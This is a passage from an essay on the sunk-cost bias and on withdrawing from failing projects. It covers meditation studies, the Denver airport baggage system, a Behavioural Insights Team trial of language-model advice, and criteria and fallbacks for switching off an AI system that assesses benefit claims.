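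### Meditation

*Debiasing the Mind Through Meditation* (Hafenbrack, Kinias and Barsade, 2014) reported a much easier remedy. Students listened to a 15-minute recording that either guided them through a meditation focused on the present or told them to let their minds wander. In a written scenario, 78% of those who had meditated resisted the sunk-cost bias, compared with 44% of the others. The paper reported a similar result with paid participants online.

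Others have been unable to reproduce meditation's effect on the bias. In *Meditation in the Workplace*, Williams and Polito (2022) gave 47 office workers a 10-minute meditation on one occasion and a recording about the English countryside on another. The workers resisted the bias 38% of the time after meditating and 43% after the other recording. A second experiment with 119 students found no effect either. Williams and Polito suggest that their meditation may have been too short, or that mind-wandering in the original study may have made the comparison group more prone to the bias.

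The second suggestion can't explain an earlier failure. *Hilft uns Meditation bessere wirtschaftliche Entscheidungen zu treffen?* (Vahl, Rittich and colleagues, 2014), a student project at the University of Göttingen, found no significant difference between meditation and either mind-wandering or no recording in experiments with 192 and 146 people. Participants did decide more rationally when no money had been spent, so there was a bias for meditation to reduce. *Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases* (Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues, 2025) also found no benefit from a different type of mindfulness exercise. Given this record, meditation isn't a sensible safeguard for an expensive decision.

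### How Denver opened its airport

Withdrawing takes more steps for an organisation than for a laboratory participant, who can just write down a smaller amount. The organisation has to notice the problem, agree on what is wrong, find another way to do the work and move people over to it. These are roughly the four phases that Montealegre and Keil (2000) identified in *De-Escalating Information Technology Projects*, their study of the baggage system at Denver International Airport.

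The city planned an airport twice the size of Manhattan. By 1992 officials had realised that moving bags across it would be a serious problem, so they commissioned BAE Automated Systems to build a computer-controlled baggage system for the whole airport.

The first phase is recognising the problem. Keil and Robey (1999), in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, point out that managers can't correct a project until they do this. In Denver the problem became hard to deny after the airport missed its planned opening in October 1993 and several later dates, and reporters watched a test in spring 1994 in which the baggage system damaged bags and threw them off the track. ProjectsAtWork puts the loss from the delay at $1 million a day.

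The next step is to re-examine the current course of action. In May 1994 the mayor, Wellington Webb, hired Logplan, a German consultancy that had no part in the original plan, to assess the system. The system broke down in Logplan's tests too, and the consultancy recommended building a backup.

In August, Webb announced that the city would build an alternative, a conventional system of conveyor belts, tugs and carts, for about $50 million. Delay was costing $1 million a day, so the new system would pay for itself if it let the airport open fifty days sooner.

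In the last phase, the city withdrew. The airport opened in February 1995, with most airlines using the conventional system. United Airlines used a reduced version of the automated system for its own concourse until 2005.

Webb had been mayor when the city commissioned the automated system, so Denver withdrew without replacing the person in charge. Webb changed course once he had an outside assessment and a practical alternative. If the city had stopped work on the automated system before it had another way to move bags, it could not have used the airport. In the decision rule, the backup raised A, the value of the best alternative. Zulkey (2023), in *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational*, uses Denver as an example of how hard such cases are to judge, and quotes the information systems professor Nicholas Berente, who said the project became "very politicized".

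Montealegre and Keil derived their four phases from the Denver case alone, so it can't also serve as a test of them. Other organisations might be willing to admit the problem only after they have found an alternative.

### Does advice from a language model help?

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies psychology to policy, tested whether people make better decisions with AI advice. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), BIT randomly assigned 3,793 adults in the UK and US to four groups. One group had no AI. Another could click to chat with a model, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. The other two groups had to send the model at least one message before answering, and for one of them BIT had told the model to ask reflective questions instead of giving answers.

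In the sunk-cost question, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when the local library offered a better room for free. Some had paid a non-refundable $300 for the hotel, while others had paid $30, with $270 due on the day. The table gives the percentage who stayed with the hotel, calculated from BIT's regression results.

| AI help | $30 paid | $300 paid | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
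| None | 22.6 | 52.0 | 29.4 |
| Optional advice | 24.3 | 46.9 | 22.6 |
| Required advice | 16.1 | 32.4 | 16.2 |
| Required reflective questions | 29.5 | 53.1 | 23.6 |

Only required advice reduced the gap by a statistically significant amount. The model's advice usually included the point that the library was better no matter how much the club had already spent. With reflective questions, people were about as likely to keep the $300 room as they were with no AI.

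Using the hotel costs another $270 in one version and nothing in the other, so the gap between them doesn't measure the sunk cost effect alone. Someone who slightly preferred not to move the meeting would have a good reason to keep the hotel if it was already paid for, but not if it would cost another $270. The clearer result is that, among people who had paid $300, required advice cut the share choosing the worse room from about 52% to 32%.

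More people also dropped out of the AI groups. Without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who received required advice and 65% of those who got reflective questions. BIT acknowledges that the benefit could shrink substantially or even reverse if the people who left would have answered very differently. Any benefit also disappeared once the AI was gone, as the groups showed no significant difference in their sunk-cost effect on a later question about using a cinema ticket for a film with terrible reviews.

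The AI's advice was not always good. In a question about magazine subscriptions, required advice made people more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option that makes another look attractive. The model correctly identified the decoy but then recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote.

A manager considering a failing project is in a harder position than someone choosing a room. BIT's researchers gave the model the full question, including that the library was better. A manager would describe the project in her own words, and if she is too optimistic, the advice will be based on an overly optimistic description. She can also ignore the advice. An AI adviser might be more useful if someone outside the project supplied the facts and saw the response.

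### What a withdrawal criterion for an AI system needs

*Cutting Your Losses*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes California's attempt to build a statewide computer system for child support. Lockheed Martin had a $75.5 million contract to build it in three years. By 1995 the estimated cost was $260 million. In 1997 a committee of the California Assembly asked how bad the project had to become before the state's technology chief would consider ending it. The state cancelled the system that November, and the final cost was as high as $345 million. The article also cites a survey in which auditors found some escalation in 30 to 40% of IT projects.

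A criterion agreed at the start can settle when to withdraw from a failing project, provided it is specific. Suppose a city council uses an AI system to assess benefit claims. If the council promises only to withdraw the system "if it performs poorly", it can later argue about what counts as poor. It could instead commit to having staff outside the project recheck 1,000 randomly chosen decisions each month, and to returning to manual assessment within a week if more than 5% are wrong two months in a row.

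This version specifies what to measure, who measures it, how much evidence is enough and what happens next. The independent recheck matters because the system's own records may show its mistakes as successes, as Robodebt's did. A missed check should also count as a failed one. Otherwise a team that expects bad results can avoid withdrawal by not collecting them.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's results suggest that the project's sponsor shouldn't write this rule alone or decide whether the system has met it. The council could give both jobs to a senior official who didn't choose the system and whose performance review doesn't depend on it. The new head of Human Services during Robodebt relied on the old team's assurances, so this official needs to get the test results directly from the people who produce them. The official also needs the authority to switch the system off without the sponsor's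 agreement.

Finally, the council needs a fallback service that can do the essential work from the day the system stops. If the council receives 10,000 claims a month and has only enough staff to assess 2,000, withdrawal would create a backlog of 8,000 in the first month. An official might then reasonably keep a bad system running because the alternative is worse. To avoid this, the council would have to keep enough trained staff or arrange to borrow them, store its records in a form people can use without the AI, and decide which claims are too urgent to wait. It would also need a way to find and correct the system's past wrong decisions.

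A fallback costs money even if the council never uses it. The council can reduce this cost by introducing the AI gradually, so that staff still handle part of the work while the council gathers evidence.

### Projects that would have recovered

Strict criteria can also end projects that were worth continuing. Most experiments on de-escalation can't detect this mistake. They give people a failing project and count any fall in commitment as an improvement, so a remedy that made managers abandon every project would get a perfect score.

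Chance alone can trigger a badly designed rule. Suppose the council considers an error rate of 5% acceptable, and the system's true rate is 4%. If staff recheck only 200 decisions a month, more than 5% of the sample will be wrong in about 18% of months. A rule that ends the project after one such month would have about a 91% chance of ending it within a year. If staff recheck 1,000 decisions a month and the rule requires two such months in a row, that chance falls below 3%. The stricter rule would still almost always catch a system with an error rate of 8% within two months.

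People also overreact to single bad results even without a rule. In another of BIT's questions, participants had driven a passenger to the airport by a route that makes drivers late 11% of the time, instead of one that does so 15% of the time. If the passenger missed the flight, participants without AI were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route next time. Required AI advice reduced this to 10 points, so it may help people stay with a good choice as well as leave a bad one.

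Stopping a good project can affect later decisions too. In two experiments by Nickel and colleagues with 302 innovation managers, those who had abandoned a promising project expected more regret about stopping a later, failing one. This led managers who focus strongly on potential gains to escalate more. A rule that wrongly ends one project could therefore make some managers more reluctant to end the next, even if it is failing.

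A larger sample doesn't help when a system really is failing but would improve with more work. Pala and colleagues object that a stopping condition set in advance can keep decision-makers from diagnosing what went wrong. The council could allow one extension if the sponsor names the fault, the cost of fixing it and the result expected by a given date, and leave the decision to the official who holds the criterion. It could also withdraw the system from live claims without ending its development. Staff would decide those claims while the developers tested the repaired system on old ones, and the council could bring it back if the error rate fell far enough.
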